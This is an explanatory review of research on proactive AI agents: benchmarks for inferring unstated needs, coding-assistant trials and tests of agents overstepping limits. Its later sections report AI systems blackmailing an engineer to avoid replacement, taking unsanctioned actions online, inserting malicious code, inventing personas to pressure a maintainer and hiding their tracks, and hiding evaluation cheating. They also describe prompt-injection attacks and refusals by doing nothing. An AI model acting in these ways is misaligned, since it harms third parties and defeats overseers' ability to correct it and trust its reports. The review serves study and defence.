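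## Experiments on whether agents can work out what people need

Horvitz's rule for choosing whether to act, ask or do nothing depends on an estimate of how likely the person is to want the help. To measure how well agents recognise unstated needs, experimenters decide what a user needs, leave it out of the request, and put evidence of it where the agent can look, such as in an old conversation or a file. The agent must then notice the need, judge whether to speak or act, and respond correctly.

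In the accounts office, an experimenter could add a payment from last week to the records, identical to one due on Friday, and ask the agent only to prepare Friday's payments. If the agent schedules the second payment, it has missed the need. If it notices the duplicate but freezes all payments to that supplier, including those for genuine bills, it has given the wrong help. Unwanted help is harder to measure, because the experimenter must also include genuine bills that look suspicious and count how often the agent queries them. Without such bills, the test can reward an agent for interfering constantly.

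### Needs hidden in files and past conversations

*π-BENCH* (2026), a test from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and nine other institutions, simulates five people at work: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each has 20 tasks, and the files and conversations from one task can matter in a later one. The tasks come from the working routines of experts in each field. Across the 100 tasks, annotators listed 524 "hidden intents", which are things the user would want but would not mention at the start, such as a preferred file format or a rule from an earlier session.

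In one task, the researcher asks for a week of meals within a price limit. The request leaves out the researcher's body measurements and doesn't say that the plan should include fallback meals and a table of the protein, fat and carbohydrate in each meal. The agent could get all of this from earlier sessions.

A second language model plays the user. After each reply from the agent, it checks the outstanding needs and gives each one it can settle a label:

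- "completed" if the agent met the need without being told about it;
- "inferred" if the agent asked a question aimed at that particular need;
- "provided" if the agent did neither and the simulated user had to bring it up.

A general question such as "anything else?" earns no credit. The proactivity score is the share of needs the agent meets or asks about, so an agent that meets five needs out of ten and asks about one scores 60%. A separate completeness score is based on a checklist of what the finished work should contain. The simulated user eventually supplies everything the agent missed, so a passive agent can still score well on completeness.

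Nine models from late 2025 and early 2026 took the test three times each, with the same tools and surrounding software.

| Model | Proactivity (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.6 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
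| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 |

Even the best model left about a third of the needs for the user to point out. Kimi K2.5 did fairly good work once it had been told all the requirements but rarely discovered them itself, while Seed2.0 Pro discovered more of them but did the work less well. The gap between completeness and proactivity scores was especially wide when the law trainee had to hand a case over to somebody else. Agents averaged 84% for completeness on these tasks and 38% for proactivity, because they drafted the document but did not raise the missing papers or the follow-up work. In drug design, where the unstated needs often followed from scientific constraints, proactivity was higher, at 85% against 68% for completeness.

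The agents' targeted questions resolved only 8% to 12% of the hidden needs across all models, and the models differed mainly in how many needs they met without asking. According to Horvitz, asking is often the best choice when an agent is moderately confident about what the user wants, so these agents may have been neglecting an easy option.

Agents often treated a request as if it stood alone, even though an earlier session contained the answer. They also completed the stated task but left the user to raise the unstated part, or didn't ask a specific question when information really was missing. Some used the right tool but didn't check the result. In one handover, the agent sent a text message and set up a to-do list, but omitted details that the next person needed.

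In a better example, an automated signal prompted GPT-5.4 for the final text of a company's public apology. GPT-5.4 did not have the approved explanation of the fault or the compensation offer, so it asked for both before writing instead of making them up.

GPT-5.4, which scored highest for proactivity, also played the user and graded much of the work, a possible source of bias. To check the grading, three human experts reviewed 120 runs and disagreed with only 1.5% of the labels for needs and 2.7% of the checklist marks. A larger weakness is that every task contains at least one hidden need, and neither score penalizes unwanted help unless it also causes a checklist item to fail. *π-BENCH* therefore measures missed needs well and wrong help fairly well, but reveals little about unwanted help.

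### Preparing while the user is away

An agent can also work between messages on its guesses about what the user will want. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called ProAct that, after each exchange, predicts up to three things the user may want next and drops any with a confidence below 0.6. It scores the rest out of 100 for relevance, timeliness, how much it has yet to find out, and how much the answer would add to what it has stored. If the average is at least 60, the agent searches for material and writes a note.

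Suppose a user schedules a project review for the next morning. In the paper's example, ProAct predicts a need for slides, scores that need at 90 and prepares an outline. It then chooses whether to notify the user, save the outline for a later reply, or store it silently. To decide, it estimates the note's value, subtracts the estimated harm of interrupting, adds 50, and sends a notification if the result is above the default threshold of 40. A note whose value equals the harm of interrupting scores 50, so ProAct may interrupt even when it estimates that this will do slightly more harm than good, whereas Horvitz's rule would have it stay silent.

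Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 synthetic scenarios in 40 fields. They generated the scenarios from hand-written examples, using invented people, organisations and facts, and reviewed each one. In one scenario, a 23-year-old with her first pay cheque asks how much her employer will add to her retirement savings. Predictably, she will next need to know how to enrol. If the agent has already explained that, the simulated user skips the question and the conversation gets shorter.

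The ordinary assistant took 8.1 turns on average to cover all the essential needs, and ProAct took 6.9, about 15% fewer. With ProAct, users had to ask for something in 8.1 turns rather than 9.1, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. A third version, which searched during idle time without predicting needs, took 8.0 turns, hardly better than the ordinary assistant. It processed about 70,000 extra tokens (short pieces of text) per scenario, compared with about 112,000 for ProAct.

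Correct predictions did not always save the user effort. ProAct anticipated at least one need in 192 of the 200 scenarios, but in 82 of those the user had to ask for as much as with the ordinary assistant, or more. Sometimes the information came too late, or the user would have asked for it in the same message anyway. In six scenarios, ProAct covered fewer essential needs than the ordinary assistant. In the worst case, which involved a museum's conservation work, the ordinary assistant covered all 14 needs and ProAct covered only seven. Hu and colleagues suggest that unrequested material can crowd out the answer the user asked for.

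It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from prediction. In the retirement example, ProAct finished in six turns and the ordinary assistant in nine, but two of the three turns saved came from a fuller first reply, which ProAct wrote before its prediction module had run. An adapted version of an older system, ProactiveAgent, proposed help on 1,173 of 1,685 turns but anticipated only 32 of the 1,572 predictable needs, compared with ProAct's 703. Yet it covered the essentials in 7.1 turns, much closer to ProAct than to the ordinary assistant. This may be partly because ProactiveAgent was given the full set of facts at every turn.

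Like π-Bench, the test does not directly measure unwanted help. The simulated user never gets annoyed, so the test cannot show whether ProAct accurately estimates how disruptive an interruption would be.

### Why an accurate detector can be a nuisance

Both benchmarks contain many needs for an agent to find, whereas most bills in an accounts office are ordinary. This difference matters a lot to anyone installing such an agent.

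Suppose the accounts agent reads 1,000 bills, and the manager would want to hear about ten of them. Its detector is right 90% of the time, whether or not a bill needs her attention. It flags nine of the ten that matter, but also 99 of the 990 that do not. The manager therefore receives 108 alerts, and only one in 12 is about a bill she wants to hear about. The table shows how this changes when real needs are more common.

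| Bills per 1,000 that need attention | Wanted alerts | Unwanted alerts | Share of alerts that are wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

With the values used earlier, where stopping a duplicate gains 10 and a question costs 1, the nine useful alerts in the first row gain 90 and the 108 questions cost 108. The manager would lose 18 overall and would do better with an agent that never spoke. An agent might also take "right 90% of the time" to mean that each alert has a 90% chance of being wanted. It would then hold all 108 payments without asking. The 99 wrong holds would cost 2 each, raising the net loss to 108.

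Finding the tenth problem bill would barely change the share of alerts that are wanted, but reducing false alarms would raise it much more. If the agent wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary bills instead of 10%, nearly half of its alerts would be wanted. A designer can also have the agent speak only when people are likely to need help, such as just after a program has crashed. Trials with programmers have tested how well they tolerate help at different moments.

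### Trials with programmers

Programming suits such trials because the assistant can read the work in progress and a computer can check the result. In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues recruited 65 students for an online trial. Each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also volunteered suggestions, in random order. The proactive assistant waited until the student had paused for five seconds and normally left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions, but it responded at once if a program failed. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore.

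Each student in the trial tried one of three versions of the proactive assistant. With the basic version, students' programs passed 18% more of the automated checks than with the ordinary assistant. The gain was 12% with a version that could also preview changes in the student's code, and about 12% with a persistent version, which waited only five seconds between rounds and made five suggestions at a time instead of three. All three gains were statistically significant.

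The students' opinions of the versions differed much more than their results. Nine in ten preferred the basic version to the ordinary assistant and eight in ten preferred the version with the preview, but only 47% preferred the persistent version. Students called it distracting and annoying, even though it had helped them get more done. The persistent version also had less guidance about what kinds of suggestion to make, so how often it made suggestions may not be the only reason they disliked it.

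The size of the benefit is also uncertain because only the proactive assistants could see the student's code. Some of the improvement may have come from that access rather than from initiative, and one student said that the proactive assistant was better because it had more context. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary assistant the code too and let only the proactive one speak first. Chen and colleagues also caution that students working on short assigned tasks in a web editor do not represent professional programmers.

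In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) observed 18 participants as they each wrote three small programs, with up to 30 minutes for each. One version of the assistant mostly waited for requests. Another sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative. A third did the same but also showed where it was working with its own cursor, and sorted its messages into threads beside the relevant code.

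The assistants intervened unprompted 398 times. Participants used 53% of these interventions and ignored or failed to notice 35%. The remaining 12% were disruptions, in which a participant stopped to deal with the assistant's action, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. Participants needed about 19 seconds to take in each reply or edit from the proactive versions, compared with 35 seconds for the version that waited to be asked. But the average task took just under 17 minutes, and this did not differ significantly between versions.

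Participants rated disruption on a seven-point scale, giving 1.6 to the version that waited, 3.8 to the proactive version with its own cursor, and 4.6 to the proactive version with no visible presence. The cursor seems to have helped, since people could see what the assistant was about to change, but the group was small and the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

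Whether participants used the assistant's help depended strongly on its timing. They used about two-thirds of the interventions that followed running a program, but ignored about half of those that came after they finished a block of code. Many of these later interventions only acknowledged the work and offered more help. Some signals were easy to misread. The assistant treated comments in the code as requests, but one participant used them as "helpful little notes for myself". It also treated a long pause as a good moment to intervene, but participants were often thinking hard and wanted to solve the problem alone.

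Chen and colleagues' assistant also offered suggestions during pauses, and most students liked its two less persistent versions. The form of the help may partly explain why these results differ from Pu and colleagues'. Students could ignore the suggestions from Chen's assistant, which appeared as collapsed one-line summaries, whereas Pu's assistants could change the program while someone was working on it. An agent that misreads a pause does less harm if it only leaves a suggestion.

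Pu and colleagues also found that half of the participants came to rely on the assistant to write the program and shifted to observing or reviewing its work. Some felt they understood the code less well, a drawback that completion times would not measure. For someone who has to maintain the program afterwards, this could outweigh the few seconds saved on each reply.

### Needs without a correct answer

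A benchmark needs a correct answer for each task. π-Bench's annotators revised or removed ambiguous tasks, and agents had to be able to find the hidden needs in the files, in past sessions or by asking a good question. ProAct's simulated users follow a list of needs fixed in advance. These choices make the scores reliable but exclude cases where reasonable people would disagree about what the agent should have done.

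Such cases came up even among Pu and colleagues' 18 programmers. Three welcomed unprompted help after their program produced an error, while two opposed it, fearing that the assistant would introduce more errors. Because programmers disagreed about the same action at the same moment, even a more capable model could not tell from the code alone whether to help. It would have to learn about the individual programmer or ask.

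People also change their minds. The accounts manager may want to hear about every suspicious bill in her first week with the agent, but only about the large ones by the third month. Neither trial lasted long enough to show such a change. Some of Chen and colleagues' students asked for a way to turn the suggestions off or change how often they appeared, because the suggestions were only sometimes useful. One student worried that constant suggestions would leave programmers with a poor understanding of their own code.

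The trials with people also used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so newer assistants may well make more relevant suggestions. The trials took place in code editors, where participants could delete or reverse bad help, so they offer little evidence about an agent that can hold a supplier's money. They also did not test whether an agent that correctly infers a need will stay within its scope when it acts.

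### The privacy cost

*π-BENCH* gives a rough measure of how much information about a person helps an agent infer what they need. It took groups of tasks that depended on one another, removed the earlier sessions and ran only the last task. Proactivity fell by 9.5 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 78.5% to 64.9%. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because these tasks were built to depend on the past. Still, an agent that remembers its user is better at anticipating what they need, which gives designers a reason to have it remember a lot.

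ProAct's memory stores the user's interests, goals, traits and demographic details. It also labels each message with an emotion, such as anger, fear or joy, and scores its intensity, so that the system can look up how the user felt at a particular time. Hu and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could infer sensitive needs or monitor people without clear consent. They recommend collecting less data, keeping it for a limited time, logging who has access, letting users delete it, and obtaining explicit consent. Their users were fictional, so the experiment put nobody's privacy at risk and did not measure how often such a system would expose private information.

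An agent that studies one person's data can also see other people's information. The accounts agent might learn from the manager's mailbox that a supplier splits its deliveries, but the same mailbox may contain employees' sick notes and complaints about pay. The manager's consent does not cover these employees, who never agreed to let an agent study them.

Removing the earlier sessions in π-Bench lowered completeness by only 2.5 points, because the simulated user supplied the missing details during the task. An operator who regularly deletes an agent's history might therefore see little drop in the quality of finished work, but users would have to repeat themselves more often.

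## Experiments on whether agents overstep their limits

An agent may correctly infer what a person needs but meet that need in a way the person would never accept. To test for this, experimenters give an agent a goal, put an obstacle in its way, and leave a route around it that is outside the agent's scope. They then count how often the agent takes that route. In the accounts office, for example, they might ask the agent to recover last week's double payment, have the bank refuse, and leave a director's password in an old email.

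A low count of password use may mean that the agents respected the limit, or that they never found the email.

### A simulated company with something to hide

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published stress tests of models working inside simulated companies. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep themselves running. Anthropic called this behaviour "agentic misalignment".

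The best-known scenario comes from the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model. In the set-up, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model could read emails implying that it would soon be replaced with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own.

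The scenario resembles the off-switch game, in which an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. In this scenario, the emails gave the agent both that reason and a way to act on it.

The experimenters wrote those emails, so estimating the risk requires knowing both how often the model resorts to blackmail in the test and how often a real office presents an agent with the same combination of motive and secret. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in half of all test runs, but only one deployment in a million offers it that combination. The expected rate is then one case in two million deployments. Nobody knows how often the combination occurs in real deployments, so the test is much better evidence that a model is capable of blackmail than of how often it will happen.

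The artificial setting may also change how the model behaves. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to read the results, or worse because it treats the people in the test as fictional. These effects work in opposite directions, so an experimenter cannot tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

### The August 2026 study

A routine cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally produced real-world evidence of agents overstepping their limits. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into a practice network and find a piece of protected data. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

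| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These percentages are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

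The other five models never overstepped, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model with a one-in-five chance of overstepping in each run would still have a 13% chance of never overstepping in nine runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them, rather than any reliable technical barrier.

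AISI had deliberately removed two common protections. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity in the public versions of the models, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. Their internet access was intentional, unlike in four incidents where Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected a supposedly offline test to the internet.

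It is less clear how well the agents understood their limits. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. However, AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the open internet only for downloads, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave as people intend.

The difficulty of the task probably contributed to the overstepping. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also cannot say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

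The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, so for up to three days only the strangers they were trying to deceive could have stopped them. AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July through general network monitoring and ended every run within about an hour.

An operator cannot rely on an agent to report when it oversteps its limits. In July 2026, AISI wrote that every model it had tested for cheating, meaning out-of-scope actions during an evaluation, had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. For the accounts manager, the bank's record of the night's transactions is better evidence than the agent's summary.

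### The September 2026 simulation

In September AISI moved its testing to a simulated internet, where an agent's attacks could not reach anyone. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this behaviour.

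AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Vague instructions therefore do not explain all of the overstepping, and carefully writing down the scope reduces the risk without removing it.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. An automatic reply is the same for every action, so it gives the agent no reason to proceed, as in the off-switch game.

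The accounts agent could mistake an automatic reply for approval. Suppose it emails the manager to ask whether it may cancel all payments to a supplier, and receives her automatic holiday reply asking colleagues to handle urgent matters as they see fit. The agent has asked, as its rules require, and could read the reply as consent. A payment system that accepts approval only through the manager's own login would prevent the agent from acting on that reply.

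AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

### Why OpenAI's own tests pointed the other way

When OpenAI launched Astra, it described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based this partly on a large simulation of its own. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

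Both results can be true. Suppose a developer's simulation had 50,000 tasks and one in 10,000 resembled the situation AISI built. At AISI's rates, Astra would complete an attack in one or two of those five tasks and Sol probably in none. A difference that small could easily go unnoticed among the results from the other tasks. A broad sample of tasks is good for estimating how often an agent oversteps in typical use, but it can easily miss a rare situation in which the agent behaves much worse. AISI's test shows what happens in a dangerous situation, but not how common that situation is.

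Differences in ability may also explain some of the gap. AISI counted completed attacks, and a weaker model can be just as willing to attack but fail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a later exercise in which AISI instructed models to attack a well-defended practice network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity, a broader measure than completed attacks, more often than the older models.

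Six days after OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence that the model can recognise a test. Socket, a software security company, reported in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings about Astra's simulated attacks, although the system card described them.

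### Reporting wrongdoing unasked

In the tests so far, nearly everyone would agree that the agent should have stayed within its limits. The system card for Claude Opus 4 also describes a harder case, in which a model finds apparent wrongdoing and reports it to outsiders without being asked. Later tests have returned to this case because an agent can overstep its limits to protect people.

Suppose the accounts agent notices monthly payments to a firm that never seems to deliver anything, finds that the firm belongs to the manager's brother, and emails the records to the police. If the manager is stealing, the agent has protected the company's owners and staff from a theft that its supervisor had every reason to hide. But if the brother provides a genuine service under a contract that the agent cannot see, the agent has disclosed confidential records and put two innocent people under suspicion.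 The agent has the same evidence in both cases, and it cannot recall the email.

Fraud is rare, so most such suspicions would be wrong, as with the alerts about bills. If 10 of the 10,000 companies using this agent have fraud in their books, and the agent detects 9 of them but also wrongly suspects 1% of the honest companies (about 100), only 9 of its 109 suspicions, or about 8%, are correct.

Suppose a correct report to the police gains 100 points and a false one loses 300. Under decision theory, the agent should then report only if it is more than 75% sure, and reporting all 109 suspicions would lose about 267 points per report on average. If the agent tells the company's owner instead, suppose it gains 80 points when the suspicion is right and loses 5 when it is wrong. The threshold falls to about 6%, and the same 109 reports gain about 2 points each on average. A suspicion far too weak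 to report to the police can therefore still be worth mentioning to someone in the company with the authority to investigate it.

An internal inquiry will not work in every case. The owner might be the thief, or the harm might be too urgent, as when a company is about to ship a medicine it knows is dangerous. An absolute ban on outside reports would therefore allow some serious harm. The case for a strict limit is that a human whistleblower who misreads the evidence accuses one employer, while thousands of copies of one model may misread the same harmless arrangement in the same way.

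Experiments in which the company is always guilty cannot show how well a model judges evidence of wrongdoing, because every report it makes is correct. A fairer test would pair each guilty company with an innocent one whose records look almost as bad, and would count both false accusations and missed frauds. It would also include forged evidence, because anyone who knows that an agent reports suspicious payments could fake some to damage a rival.

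### Prompt injection

Prompt injection misleads an agent with false instructions planted in what it reads, rather than with forged evidence about the facts. Nothing in the text a model receives reliably marks which parts carry its operator's authority. For example, an email to the accounts office might include a sentence, supposedly from the finance director, telling the agent to send future payments to a new account.

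The attack can also affect a chatbot that searches the web, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents are more exposed because they collect material from many sources by themselves, pass the result of one tool to the next, and can act on a planted instruction at once. An operator can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but filtering comes too late once an agent has sent an email.

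Each additional tool gives the attacker something else to use. If the accounts agent can only read invoices, a planted instruction can at worst make it produce a false summary. With access to email, it can leak the company's records, and with access to the bank, it can send money. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent's memory can prolong the damage. If the agent saves the false account number as a fact about the supplier, it may keep paying the thief long after someone deletes the email.

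Human approval matters because attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of getting an agent to change bank details, and an attacker sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a person must approve every change and catches nine bad changes in ten, the chance falls to about 10%. An operator who removes the approval to save time makes the attack more than six times as likely to succeed, even though the agent is no easier to fool.

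*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) compares four models in simulated tests. It comes from the research team behind Kicker, a personal health assistant. The tests include instructions planted in emails and tool output, and attempts to exploit expired permissions and stored memories. Each model was tested on 47 such cases three times, with invented mailboxes and no ability to send anything.

| Model | Violations in 141 attack runs | Legitimate tasks completed |
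|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 (0%) | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 (0.7%) | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 (2.1%) | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13 (9.2%) | 45.9% |

In all three of its violations, GPT-5.6 Sol put private health information into drafts addressed to the attacker. Claude Opus 5.5 committed no violations, but it returned 18 empty replies, all in attack cases, so it avoided some of the attacks by doing nothing. Sol also graded the runs, and its judgement is the only basis for counting 12 of the 13 violations by Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model.

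Even a 2% rate is worrying for an agent that reads hundreds of messages a day, if attackers write more than a few of them. The Kicker team also had trouble cleaning up afterwards. It deleted an itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone, but the itinerary reappeared after 11 minutes without activity, apparently because the assistant had extracted it again from the original message. Similarly, an operator who deletes a false account number from an agent's memory may see it return unless she also deletes the email it came from.

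### A standing instruction to be more independent

*Safe Personal RSI* mainly examines what happens when a developer rewrites an agent's permanent instructions. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means changing only those instructions, not the model.) Developers have good reasons to encourage initiative, since users tire of being asked to confirm everything. The Kicker team wanted to know whether an edit that encourages initiative also changes what the agent treats as permitted.

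It tested two deliberately risky edits. The "autonomy" edit encouraged the agent to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf and to report completed work briefly. The "stress" edit pressed it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and ask no further questions. The owner's tasks and the attackers' emails stayed the same. The table gives the number of violations in 140 attack runs.

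| Model | Original instructions | Autonomy edit | Stress edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 39 | 55 |

The autonomy edit nearly doubled violations for the smallest model but barely changed them for the two GPT models. The stress edit raised Luna's rate from zero to almost 9%. In one case, a buyer offers 70% of the asking price for something the owner is selling. The agent learns what the buyer wants from the offer, but only the owner can accept the offer.

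During development, the team looked more closely at how Qwen3-14B handled prices and job offers. It overstepped in 30% of runs with the original instructions, 82% with the autonomy edit, and 34% after the team removed the edit. These figures are approximate because the team ran some cases more often than others, but the drop after removal is good evidence that the edit caused the increase.

An instruction to accept reasonable offers sounds like permission, so an owner who had written it herself could hardly complain about a sale at 70%. In practice, however, the developer writes these instructions once for every user. An update may tell the agent of the accounts office's manager to settle reasonable demands without asking, and she may find out only when it agrees to a supplier's late fee.

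The same experiments also tested a defence. In a separate set of 84 attack runs, GPT-5.6 Luna committed nine violations under the stress edit. The team had another model rewrite the faulty instructions using records of the failures, and the violations fell to zero. Luna also completed its legitimate tasks safely in all 87 runs, up from 78, so the improvement did not come from refusing to work. In one case before the rewrite, Luna had drafted a message disclosing a patient's blood pressure and medication to an outside company. With the rewritten instructions, it summarised the request and asked the owner first.

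A broad rule about authority that the researchers wrote by hand worked as well as the elaborate repair, but a narrow rule did not. Under stronger attacks, Qwen3-14B committed 58 violations in 84 runs with no added rule. A rule against sharing passwords and verification codes reduced this only to 56, because most of the attacks had other targets. A repair developed on a different model reduced it to 15, so the agent still overstepped in about 18% of runs.

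These were familiar types of attack, and the attackers in the comparison could not study the new rule to find a way round it. A limit enforced outside the model does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions. In another of the team's tests, an agent with read-only access to an email account tried to save a draft. The assistant's own software failed to check the permission, but the simulated email provider refused the request and nothing changed.

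### How far the tests agree

GPT-5.6 Sol had a nearly perfect score in Kicker's tests but attacked outside targets in 6.3% of AISI's simulated runs. Results often conflict like this. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 and ran 12 models on four of them, covering harmful requests, prompt injection and goal misalignment (pursuing a goal in a way that violates its intent). They then checked whether the models ranked in a similar order on all four.

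Their measure, Kendall's W, is 1 if every test gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings cancel out. W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so there was no sign of agreement. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. The result corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of tests, so models that ranked higher on one test tended, if anything, to rank slightly lower on another.

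With only four tests, Li and colleagues cannot show that such tests never agree. The tests also measure different things, and a model could well be good at refusing a criminal's request but poor at noticing a planted instruction. The result is mainly a reason not to call any model "safe" because of one score. Someone buying an accounts agent should care about its record with forged invoices and payment limits, and she can learn little about either from a high rank for refusing to help criminals.

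Percentages from different tests are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues cite one benchmark in which even the safest agent mishandled its tools 23.9% of the time, and another in which planted instructions fooled GPT-4 in 24% to 47% of cases. The second figure is roughly ten to twenty times Kicker's 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may have become that much harder to fool, but the figures don't establish it, because the attacks, the tools and the definition of success also changed.

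Li and colleagues also find that benchmark designers concentrate on outside pressure, such as attackers and malicious users, and pay less attention to failures that arise within the agent. An agent can, for example, lose track of a rule without any bad motive. When a long task fills the amount of text a model can take in, the surrounding software summarises the earlier part to make room, and the summary may omit a rule such as "confirm before acting". Hadeliya and colleagues, cited in the review, found that models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens. An accounts agent could pass a short test of its payment limits and then lose the manager's instruction halfway through a night's work.

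## How much autonomy people give agents in use

An accounts manager can have her agent ask before every payment, then tell it to stop asking after a month of clicking "approve." Experiments are of little use for measuring how often people do this, because the experimenter usually sets the agent's permissions. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents and keep records of how customers use them.

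Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers Claude Code, its programming agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. These agents do more varied work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link their tool calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the records and staff could not inspect them by hand. The study therefore relies on Anthropic's own model to measure how its products are used, though Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could.

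### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns changed much in length. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

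Running time rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Running time is weak evidence for this, because an agent may run longer when it is slow or stuck, and a better model may finish the same task sooner.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* partly replicates these results with Claude Code records from its client companies in spring 2026. The median turn lasted about a minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Some of that time was idle. One agent, for example, spent over three hours waiting for an automated software process to finish. Jellyfish also reports little human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, but it counts a turn as over whenever a person steps in, so long turns have little involvement almost by definition.

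In Anthropic's data, users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

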